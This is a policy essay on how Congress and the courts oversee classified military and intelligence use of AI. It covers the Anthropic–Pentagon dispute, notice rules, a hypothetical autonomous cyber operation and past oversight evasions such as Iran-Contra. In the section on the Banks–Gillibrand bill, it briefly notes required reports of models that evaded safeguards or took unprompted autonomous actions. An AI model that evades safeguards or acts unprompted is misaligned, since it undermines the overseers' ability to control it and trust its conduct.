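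Outsiders depend on press reports for even basic facts about how the military uses these models. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relaying Al Jazeera, US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Neither report establishes whether the military crossed one of Anthropic's limits.

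On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). That phrase contains no exceptions, but OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts ban using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

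If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it refused to accept from Anthropic. The wording may differ, or the contracts may let the Pentagon decide whether a use breaks the limits. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. The public has only OpenAI's description of the limits, and the Pentagon holds most of the evidence on whether officials obey them.

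Congress could set the limits itself. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three bills by Senators Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff that would do so. Slotkin's would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. She argues that the quarrel with Anthropic might not have happened if such rules had been law.

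Schiff's bill is the most useful for oversight because it would make the Pentagon keep records of how it chose targets and review a weapons system again when its AI changes significantly. An inspector could read those records, whereas with only a prohibition, somebody would still have to discover the violation.

### The rulings and the move to other models

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. She found that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments and administrative procedure law. Her order also ended Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

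On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The majority asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. It held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems.

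The second ruling matters beyond Anthropic because it means a safety limit can count as a national security risk even if the developer adopted it in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

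Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also argued that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes.

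On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

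Meanwhile the Pentagon moved its classified work to other models. Michael said in September that about 90% had moved, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or queries. When CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic had refused. He didn't rule out other uses, and outsiders can't tell whether there are any.

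Michael now considers it a mistake to have relied on one model, and he is probably right as a matter of procurement. But using several models makes inspection harder, because an inspector general who wants to know which model helped produce a targeting recommendation may now need version histories from several developers.

### Which rules leave classified use out

It is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers internal models, but Article 2(3) explicitly excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries.

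If the French army runs a commercial model on a secret network, the Act doesn't govern that system. The developer still has duties for the version it sells to civilians. If the army lent its system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use, as Recital 24 explains.

American rules for civilian agencies exclude "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, commanding military forces or handling classified information. The White House's Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to inventory their AI uses only for systems outside this category, as Patel notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025). The office's guidance has also excused the Defense Department from listing individual uses. The public inventories may therefore omit even GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform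 for millions of staff, even though it handles unclassified work.

President Biden tried to narrow this gap in October 2024 with a memorandum on AI in national security and an accompanying framework. Agencies had to make yearly inventories of systems with a high impact on rights or safety. Their oversight staff had to report to agency heads each year and publish as much of those reports as practicable. The memorandum did not provide for publishing the inventories.

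It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, and he ordered a review of policies made under that order. In July 2025 Patel still described its requirements as current. A president can withdraw or replace such a memorandum without Congress, and outsiders can't use unpublished inventories to check whether agencies still comply. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary government testing of frontier models, but testing a model doesn't reveal how an agency uses it.

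### The double black box

Ashley Deeks writes in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay published ahead of her book of the same name, that classified decisions are hard to oversee even without AI, because Congress has few expert staff and courts usually defer to the executive. With AI, an overseer who gains access to the classified information may still be unable to tell whether an opaque model's recommendation was sound, or who is to blame if it was wrong.

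In an example from Patel's review, members of Congress may not know that an intelligence report drew on AI, so they wouldn't think to ask about the model's error rate. Government lawyers face a similar problem when a contractor has trained the model and they can't trace its data.

Deeks thinks that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even when officials act in good faith, and that outsiders with different interests can correct these faults. Her main proposal is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute. Failing that, Congress could require reports like those it receives on offensive cyber operations or on sending troops into hostilities. It could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She would also have several executive agencies jointly review high-risk tools before use.

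Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the reporting models for covert actions and troop deployments fit AI systems. A covert action or a troop deployment is a distinct event that an official can report. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day and influence thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to decide which of them justify a notice. The committee that receives the notice may also depend on whether the activity falls under Title 10 or under Title 50, which covers intelligence.

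Tying reports to types of use and to incidents would avoid a flood of notices, and Gillibrand's June bill takes roughly that approach. It would require senior written approval for "high-consequence" uses such as lethal targeting support, cyber operations and nuclear command. The Pentagon would have to notify the congressional defence committees 15 days before using AI in those operations, or within 48 hours afterwards in some circumstances, according to Defense One (2026). Congress would then learn how the Pentagon uses AI as a customer, which most proposals about developers don't cover.

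Deeks also hopes that allies, states and technology companies can act as checks, because the government needs their help. Patel thought companies were unlikely to restrain agencies, since the companies were pressing for more military use of AI and could themselves be careless or untruthful about their systems. Anthropic was willing to try, and the Pentagon replaced it. A company can refuse to take part, but it has much less power to restrain the Pentagon when the Pentagon has eight other suppliers.

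Companies can still tell Congress what they know, but Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes that riskier. Federal contractors must now notify the White House and the contracting agency when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, as National Law Review explains in *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that does not comply could lose its contracts.

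The White House says the order protects executive privilege from congressional overreach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), the order came as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January and investigate government contracts. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide. Until then, an AI developer that receives a committee's questions about a classified deployment has to consult the government, which is both its customer and the subject of the committee's investigation.

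### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026, and it drew wider attention in October. The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its AI suppliers. Banks wants to stop foreign spies and disloyal employees from stealing models, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without commonsense guardrails.

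Senate bill S. 5601 would cover companies that have, or seek, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The bill could therefore cover a contractor such as Palantir that builds on another company's model. For the 2025 agreements, coverage may depend largely on whether officials count the $200 million maximum or the amount they have actually spent.

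The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to describe their security measures, who can access the model weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report past cases where a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. From the reports on model behaviour, the Pentagon could learn more about a developer's internal incidents than California's regulator does.

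Reports of urgent national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, would be due within 72 hours of discovery. Pentagon contractors already have 72 hours to report certain cyber incidents, so the more important change is the wider range of reportable events.

Accounts of the bill's seven-day rule differ. Vincent describes it as the contractor's deadline for reporting serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that the issue is material. Under that rule, a company could delay its report by taking longer to decide whether an issue is material. The Vanguard USA instead describes it as the defence secretary's deadline for passing urgent notices to the armed services committees. The bill may contain both deadlines. The notification system grew out of Senator Gillibrand's June bill, and her office lists the contractor's deadline in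 that bill.

Even on the broader reading, Congress would hear mainly about dangers at the supplier. If an agency used a model for unlawful surveillance and the software worked as designed, the contractor would have no security incident to report, and it might not know about the surveillance. The reported provisions would not give the public or an outside auditor any information about how officials use the models.

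The Senate Armed Services Committee has the bill, and neither chamber has passed it. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They could try to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* says Banks worked on such a reporting duty in that act. But lawmakers had not agreed on the act's final text by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

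*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), a House proposal from June, is a weaker alternative. It would have the Pentagon issue nonbinding guidance to AI contractors on insider threats.

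## How the choice of legal authority or unit changes who is told

The US government can run the same secret operation through an intelligence agency, a military command or a closed programme. That choice determines which members of Congress hear about it, and whether they hear before it starts or only after it ends. Congress wrote the main rules before frontier models reached classified networks, and none of the provisions described below requires officials to say that a model carried out the operation.

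### Covert action and the presidential finding

Covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) allows it only if the president determines in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may approve the action before writing the finding, but must record the decision at the time and complete the finding within 48 hours. Under § 3094, no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

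The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may instead tell only eight leaders: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the two party leaders in each chamber. The eight must receive written reasons for the restriction, and the other committee members must receive a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or write a new statement of reasons, and the section sets no limit on renewals. A president who gives no advance notice to anyone must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the section does not define.

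In 2010, Congress added a requirement that these reports be in writing. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described earlier limited notifications as oral and often cursory.

Either intelligence committee can request any material an agency holds about a covert action, including the action's legal basis. That should cover a model's logs and test results, although agencies may consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. The committees have no veto, and under another provision of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can begin without their approval.

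A finding must list the government bodies that will participate significantly and state whether any outside third party will too. A contractor doesn't count as a third party, so a finding could omit the company that supplied the model. The president must also report significant changes to an action already under way. Letting a model choose targets by itself might be a significant change, because the test includes a significant risk of loss of life and any need for wider authority. Replacing one developer's model with another's probably would not be.

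### Military operations under Title 10

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities", but § 3093 does not define a traditional military activity. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that lawyers have argued about the boundary for years. The Pentagon distinguishes its "clandestine" operations from covert action, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS*. Congress has largely settled the question for cyber operations through section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so they need no presidential finding.

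Military cyber operations have their own reporting rules. Under § 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers) in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist group or a country with which US forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and if at least one listed risk is medium or high. The risks include collateral effects, political retaliation and unwanted detection. The secretary may also decide that other operations against such targets warrant notice.

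The rating for political retaliation comes from the operation's own planning documents, so the people who want to run the operation can influence whether Congress hears about it promptly. If they rate every risk as low, the defence committees may not hear of it until their quarterly briefing on military cyber activity. The neighbouring § 396 requires notice within 48 hours after the armed forces use a cyber weapon that a military department has approved under international law. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* sets the same deadline for a category of operations that Malik and colleagues describe as centred on killing or capturing particular people.

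These deadlines run from the end of the operation or the use of the weapon. That makes little difference for a raid that lasts a night. But an AI agent could work inside a foreign network for months, and the 48 hours might not start until it had finished.

### Special access programmes and waivers

A special access programme needs its own notice, separate from any notice about an operation. Under § 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon can't start one until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The section also provides for annual reports with a brief description, milestones and costs for each programme, but an editorial note in the Code lists those annual duties as having ended on 31 December 2021. Unless Congress has since restored them, the notice before a programme starts is the main one § 119 guarantees.

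The defence secretary can waive the inclusion of particular information in a report if including it would harm national security. In such a "waived" programme, that information goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the two defence appropriations subcommittees. At most 12 people receive it, and the section gives them no right to share it with their staff.

The waiver applies to the reports and to notices of changes in classification, but not to the 30-day wait. As § 119 is worded, the defence committees should therefore learn of even a waived programme before it begins. The U.S. Code lets the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, waive the wait as well.

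The Pentagon also restricts access through what it calls alternative compensatory control measures. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* imposes a similar 30-day wait, but the secretary may start a programme at once and notify the committees within 10 days if delay would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The same section bars the secretary from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction. That ban is hard to reconcile with waivers that keep information from most committee members, but Congress has left both in force.

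### White House offices and the president's chatbot

The covert action rules apply to every "entity" of the government, so White House staff can't lawfully avoid a finding by running an operation themselves. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, White House staff at the National Security Council ran extensive covert operations before Congress learned of them.

Congress closed part of this gap in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, § 3348a of Title 50, applies to parts of the government that have no other duty to report special access programmes. It also covers any similar sensitive programme, "including one established at the direction of the President". A covered office must notify the four party leaders in Congress, wait 30 days, and brief them before spending any money.

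The section doesn't mention the White House, but its definition seems broad enough to include White House offices. A White House lawyer might dispute that. If an office counts as a "department or agency", the report goes to several committees instead of the four leaders under a neighbouring rule in the U.S. Code.

Records rules also differ by office. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI prompts and answers as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business, although each agency decides when a use qualifies. For the president and close advisers, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes official records public property and governs their release after the president leaves office. Until then, the public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get National Security Council records, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1996 that the council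 is not an agency under that act.

On 29 October 2026, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior minority members of the judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about his use of AI chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted to know how the White House keeps prompts and answers, which contracts it has with suppliers, who can see the data, how it detects breaches of its rules, and whether any past use had raised concerns.

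The letter requests information, and its main example comes from press reports claiming that in December 2025 Trump spent hours in the Oval Office talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The letter also cites, as examples of AI misuse, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children and preparations to intercept a ship that the military had misidentified. Raskin and Garcia wrote conditionally about the school strike, saying that Americans have a right to know *if* the military acted on a chatbot's faulty advice.

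Even if the account of the Grok conversation is accurate, the conversation probably required no notice to Congress, because asking a chatbot for advice is not a covert action, a military operation or a special access programme. The remaining law is the Presidential Records Act, which Raskin and Garcia believe covers both the prompts and the answers. As members of the minority, they could only make requests, but a Democratic majority in January could issue subpoenas.

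### One cyber operation through four channels

Suppose the United States wants to cut the power to a missile factory in a country it is not at war with, without admitting responsibility. An AI agent enters the local electricity company's network on 1 March. It finds its own way from machine to machine, with no person approving each step. On 31 May it switches off the power, and the operation ends.

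If the Central Intelligence Agency runs the agent, the president must sign a finding, and the intelligence committees must receive it before 1 March. Members can then ask what the agent may do on its own and request its logs while it is still running. If the president tells only the eight leaders, the other committee members learn little more than that something is happening.

If US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, runs the same agent, the operation needs no finding and the intelligence committees don't have to be told. Planners would struggle to rate the risk of retaliation as low, so the defence committees should get a notice, but it isn't due until 2 June. They might hear of the operation at a quarterly briefing in spring, which would cover everything the command did from January to March.

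A waived programme further restricts who is told under the military route. The Pentagon would have told the defence committees about the programme at least 30 days before it started, perhaps years before anyone planned this attack. It must still give notice after the operation, because the waiver in § 119 does not extend to § 395. But the committee staff who read that notice may not know how the agent works, and the few members who do know may have no cleared expert to ask.

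In the last case, White House staff direct the operation. If they work through the agency or the command, that body's rules still apply. If they hire a contractor and run the agent from their own office, the law still requires a finding, and § 3348a may require notice to the four party leaders. The people who would have to prepare those notices work closely with the people running the operation. The logs may be stored on a contractor's computers, where neither the CIA's inspector general nor the Pentagon's would normally look.

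| Who runs it | Who must hear | When | Who could inspect the model or its logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | The intelligence committees, or only the eight leaders | Before 1 March, unless the president justifies late notice | Either intelligence committee, on request; the agency's inspector general |
| Military command | The defence committees | By 2 June if the operation is "sensitive"; otherwise at a quarterly briefing | The defence committees, if they know to ask; the Pentagon's inspector general |
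| Waived Pentagon programme | The defence committees that the programme exists; up to 12 members for the withheld details | 30 days before the programme starts; for the operation, as for a military command | The briefed members; inspectors with access to the programme |
| White House staff, from their own office | The intelligence committees or the eight leaders; arguably also the four party leaders | Before 1 March; 30 days before any sensitive programme starts | The intelligence committees, on request; the White House has no inspector general of its own |

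The CIA route gives Congress the earliest reliable notice and the clearest right to the logs. Under the military route, more members can learn the same facts, but probably too late to object. In all four cases, officials could comply fully and still describe the agent only as a "cyber capability", so a committee might not know to ask about the model.

Senator Gillibrand's June bill would improve the military route most, because its usual 15 days' advance notice would cover AI used in cyber operations.

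### Whether the Pentagon can waive its testing rules

An overseer who does learn of the agent will want to see how officials tested it, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes it easier for officials to skip tests. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress.

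Officials can therefore waive testing rules that the department wrote for itself, but not rules that Congress enacted. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* notes that the defence authorisation act for 2026 includes binding requirements on AI cybersecurity, assessment teams and AI sandboxes. The board cannot waive these. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth described the same limit in a speech while promising to "blow up" barriers that include testing.

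A statutory duty to report to Congress offers less protection when the report depends on work that only a departmental rule requires. Section 396, for example, requires the Pentagon to report the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, but the reviews are required only by a Pentagon directive. If the board decided that it could waive a review, the committees would receive no result from it.

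The memo argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for lengthy tests. Some of the department's tests probably suit aircraft better than software that changes every month. That is a reason to design faster tests, but waiving the existing ones doesn't create them. The memo establishes what the board may do, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has already deployed untested models by this route.

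### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues proposed a single rule for such operations in October 2026. It would cover offensive systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one, and that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. In the missile factory example, legislators would hear about the deployment in the first days of March at the latest, regardless of whether the CIA or Cyber Command ran the agent.

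The notice would confirm that officials had recorded who deployed the system and who commanded it, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects but omit the underlying secret evidence. The oversight body could later publish a redacted summary.

A government could satisfy such a rule by filing a perfunctory form. Malik and colleagues would therefore let legislators question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the deployment. Inventing consistent answers about what they weighed would be much harder for several people than writing that a review took place. The argument is sensible but, as they acknowledge, untested. Research on Congress suggests that legislators tend to avoid this kind of laborious checking and wait for someone to report a problem.

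They then compared oversight bodies in six countries, to see which could lawfully receive the notice.

| Country | Body | Legal right to classified material | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both accept that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | Little for covert action; military operations go to other committees |
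| India | Standing Committee on Defence | No | It relies on what the government volunteers |
| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The government must inform it, but may refuse | It oversees three intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions for them |
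| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

Under existing law, only the American committees could receive the notice, and only for covert action. In Britain, France and Australia, the laws that give legislators access to secrets exclude current operations. Malik and colleagues think this exclusion made the access politically acceptable. They prefer Canada's approach, in which a minister can postpone a review of an ongoing activity but must give reasons, and the review can go ahead once the activity ends.

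The comparison rests on their own reading of the statutes. To check it, they had a language model classify the same bodies in three separate runs, and in all three only the American committees qualified. This check adds little support, because the runs matched the published scores exactly only 53% of the time, and models that read the same texts can misread them in the same way.

Their account of American law also overlooks § 395, which already sets a 48-hour deadline for notice of sensitive cyber operations. They wrongly argue that a single quarterly briefing covers all of the Pentagon's offensive cyber operations, and contrast this with the 48-hour notice for operations against named people. The gap in US law is therefore narrower than they claim, but it still includes operations that planners rate as low risk and agents that work for months before the 48-hour period begins.

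Officials could also avoid the 72-hour rule by never making the internal decision that triggers it. Malik and colleagues admit this weakness and suggest tying the duty to the authorisation itself. That helps where somebody signs an authorisation for each deployment, but it would help less if a commander approved an agent once for general use and the agent then found its own targets.

### For and against separate channels

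Speed is the most practical argument for separate channels. A cyber unit defending a network may have only minutes to respond, and a rule that allows notice afterwards lets it act first. The argument is weaker for a planned attack such as the one on the missile factory, because giving Congress advance notice does not require waiting for permission.

Protecting sources is a better reason to restrict who is told. The agent might depend on a password from one engineer at the electricity company, who could die if this became known. Telling eight people is safer than telling two full committees and their staff. But an oversight body can often judge an operation without such details. It needs to know what the model may do and how often it fails, and neither fact would identify the engineer.

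Command responsibility also favours some separation. Military officers answer to the defence secretary and the president, and the defence committees know the forces and control their budgets. If two sets of committees oversaw every operation, each might assume that the other was checking it. Defenders of executive power go further, arguing that the president, as commander in chief, must be free to decide how to conduct operations and whom to trust with secrets. Congress has accepted part of that argument by requiring notice of covert action without claiming a right to approve it.

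The case against separate channels is that officials who know the rules can choose between them. An official who expects awkward questions from the intelligence committees can give the job to a military command, which needs no finding and reports afterwards. The channels are also less distinct in practice than in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes occasional confusion over whether the intelligence or the defence committees have jurisdiction, because military and intelligence activities can require the same concealment and carry the same risks. Limited notice can also shield a programme from informed objection, as critics said of the warrantless surveillance that began after the attacks of September 2001.

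Abolishing the channels would be a mistake, because some choices reflect which unit has the skills or already has access to the target. Making the choice matter less would be more useful. Congress could require every notice, whichever channel it goes through, to include the model and version, what the model may do without approval, and who holds the logs. It could also require notice when a long-running agent starts work. The military could still act quickly and the CIA could still protect its sources, but officials would gain less by moving an operation from one to the other.

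## Past cases of moving an activity out of an overseer's reach

Officials chose between channels of oversight long before AI agents existed. Investigators have reconstructed some of those choices in enough detail to show how a gap in oversight opened and what people did to close it. Four of the five cases here concern the US government: the Iran-Contra affair, the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001, a Pentagon espionage unit, and the purchase of personal data from brokers. The fifth concerns the energy company Enron, which moved debts into entities it did not report as its own.

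### Iran-Contra

In the early 1980s the CIA armed and supervised the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Congress restricted this support through a series of spending bans named after Representative Edward Boland. The first, in 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The Reagan administration argued that only the United States' own purpose counted, so it could keep paying rebels who plainly meant to overthrow that government. The investigating committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), describes how Congress later widened the wording. From October 1984, no money available to the CIA, the Defense Department or "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" could support the contras' fighting, directly or indirectly.

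President Reagan still wanted the contras to survive, and the work of supporting them moved to the National Security Council (NSC) staff in the White House. The NSC advises the president, and its staff traditionally coordinated policy and left operations to the agencies. Now one staff member, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, took charge of supplying the rebels. According to the U.S. Congress's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the president, his national security adviser and the NSC staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries between June 1984 and early 1986. Private donors gave another $2.7 million. North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, who worked with his associate Albert Hakim to set up a private organisation called "the Enterprise", which had its own aircraft, airfield, ship and Swiss bank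 accounts.

The same people ran secret missile sales to Iran, which President Reagan hoped would free American hostages in Lebanon. In February 1986 the Enterprise charged Iran over $6 million more for 1,000 missiles than it paid the US government, and North directed part of the profit to the contras. Reagan signed findings for the Iran sales, one of them after the shipment it covered, but none for the contra operation. On the advice of John Poindexter, by then his national security adviser, he did not report the Iran sales to Congress.

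The legal argument for using the NSC staff was that they only coordinated policy, so they were not "involved in intelligence activities" and the ban did not apply to them. Bretton Sciaroni, counsel to the Intelligence Oversight Board, supported this in a written opinion at the time. He had never practised law before taking that job, and he assumed the NSC had no operational role because nobody had told him what North was doing. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, believed the ban did cover the staff (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Nobody asked the Justice Department to settle the question.

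Poindexter kept Sciaroni's conclusion secret because he feared that Congress would respond by closing the gap. Hiding a legal argument so that legislators cannot answer it is a way of avoiding oversight, even if the argument is sound. The investigating committees thought this argument was weak, because the law would be meaningless if officials could escape it by giving the same job to a different office. The Independent Counsel's *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993) also concluded that the support had violated the ban.

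Some Republican members defended the White House in separate views that the U.S. Congress published with the report. Senator Orrin Hatch argued that the Constitution lets the president lead in foreign affairs, and that needless interference by Congress had helped cause the scandal. Representative Henry Hyde blamed Congress's wavering over the contras. Their colleague Bill McCollum's view that the president should have confronted Congress openly is a good answer to both.

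In August 1985, three congressional committees questioned McFarlane about North, and he assured them that the staff were obeying the letter and spirit of the law. The House Intelligence Committee asked again in 1986, and North denied raising money for the contras or giving them military advice. The denials worked until that October, when one of Secord's planes was shot down over Nicaragua. Sandinista troops captured a crew member, who admitted delivering military supplies to the contras, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). On 3 November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. On 22 November a Justice Department official found an unshredded memorandum about the diverted profits. North later testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua had known about his operation all along.

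Congress adopted many of the committees' recommendations in the 1991 law that still governs covert action. The law requires a written finding even when White House staff run the operation, and a finding can't authorise breaking any statute. The committees had also complained that the CIA's internal inspectors seemed to lack the resources or tenacity to uncover key facts, and Congress gave the agency an independent inspector general in 1989.

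The committees wanted every finding to lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and they wanted Congress to be told of every covert action within 48 hours of the finding. Neither proposal became law. The 1991 law kept the requirement of notice "in a timely fashion", which had been in force when Reagan withheld the Iran sales from Congress for more than a year. No operation on this scale run by NSC staff has come to light since, but that is weak evidence that the reforms have worked, because Congress's questions failed to uncover this one. Congress evidently still saw a gap, since in 2022 it added a duty to report sensitive programmes set up at a president's direction.

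### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get approval from a special court before it conducts electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications into and out of the country without that approval if one party seemed to have links to al-Qaeda. Officials reviewed the programme about every 45 days, but they all worked for the executive branch.

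In January 2006, the Department of Justice set out the government's legal argument in *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency*. The department argued that the president's constitutional role as commander in chief included the power to spy on an enemy in wartime without a warrant. It also argued that Congress had approved the surveillance in September 2001, when it authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, because intercepting an enemy's messages is a normal part of using force. FISA forbids electronic surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department concluded that the programme complied with FISA because the authorisation of force was such a statute. It added that, if there was any doubt, courts should avoid reading FISA in a way that conflicted with the president's constitutional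 powers.

A serious weakness in the argument about the authorisation of force is that FISA already had a wartime rule, which lets the president conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. Congress is very unlikely to have removed that limit indefinitely, without anyone remarking on it, in a resolution that never mentions surveillance.

The department's paper also came more than four years after the programme began. Five inspectors general later investigated how the White House had obtained its original legal approval, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* summarises their 2009 report. The programme started before any legal memorandum justified it. The White House then relied on one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, whose superiors mostly did not know about the work. Only three people in the department, including Yoo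 and Attorney General John Ashcroft, had been briefed in the early years. The inspectors general found that Ashcroft approved the programme for two and a half years under a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing.

When more of the department's lawyers gained access, they found faults in Yoo's work, and in 2004 the deputy attorney general and the director of the FBI both threatened to resign. Bush signed that year's authorisation on the word of his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. A former official who took part told the newspaper that the administration had wanted to prevent another attack, which everyone expected, not to enlarge the president's powers. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why so few government lawyers could see the programme. Yoo therefore had no colleagues who could correct his opinion, much as Sciaroni had lacked the facts when he reached his on the contras.

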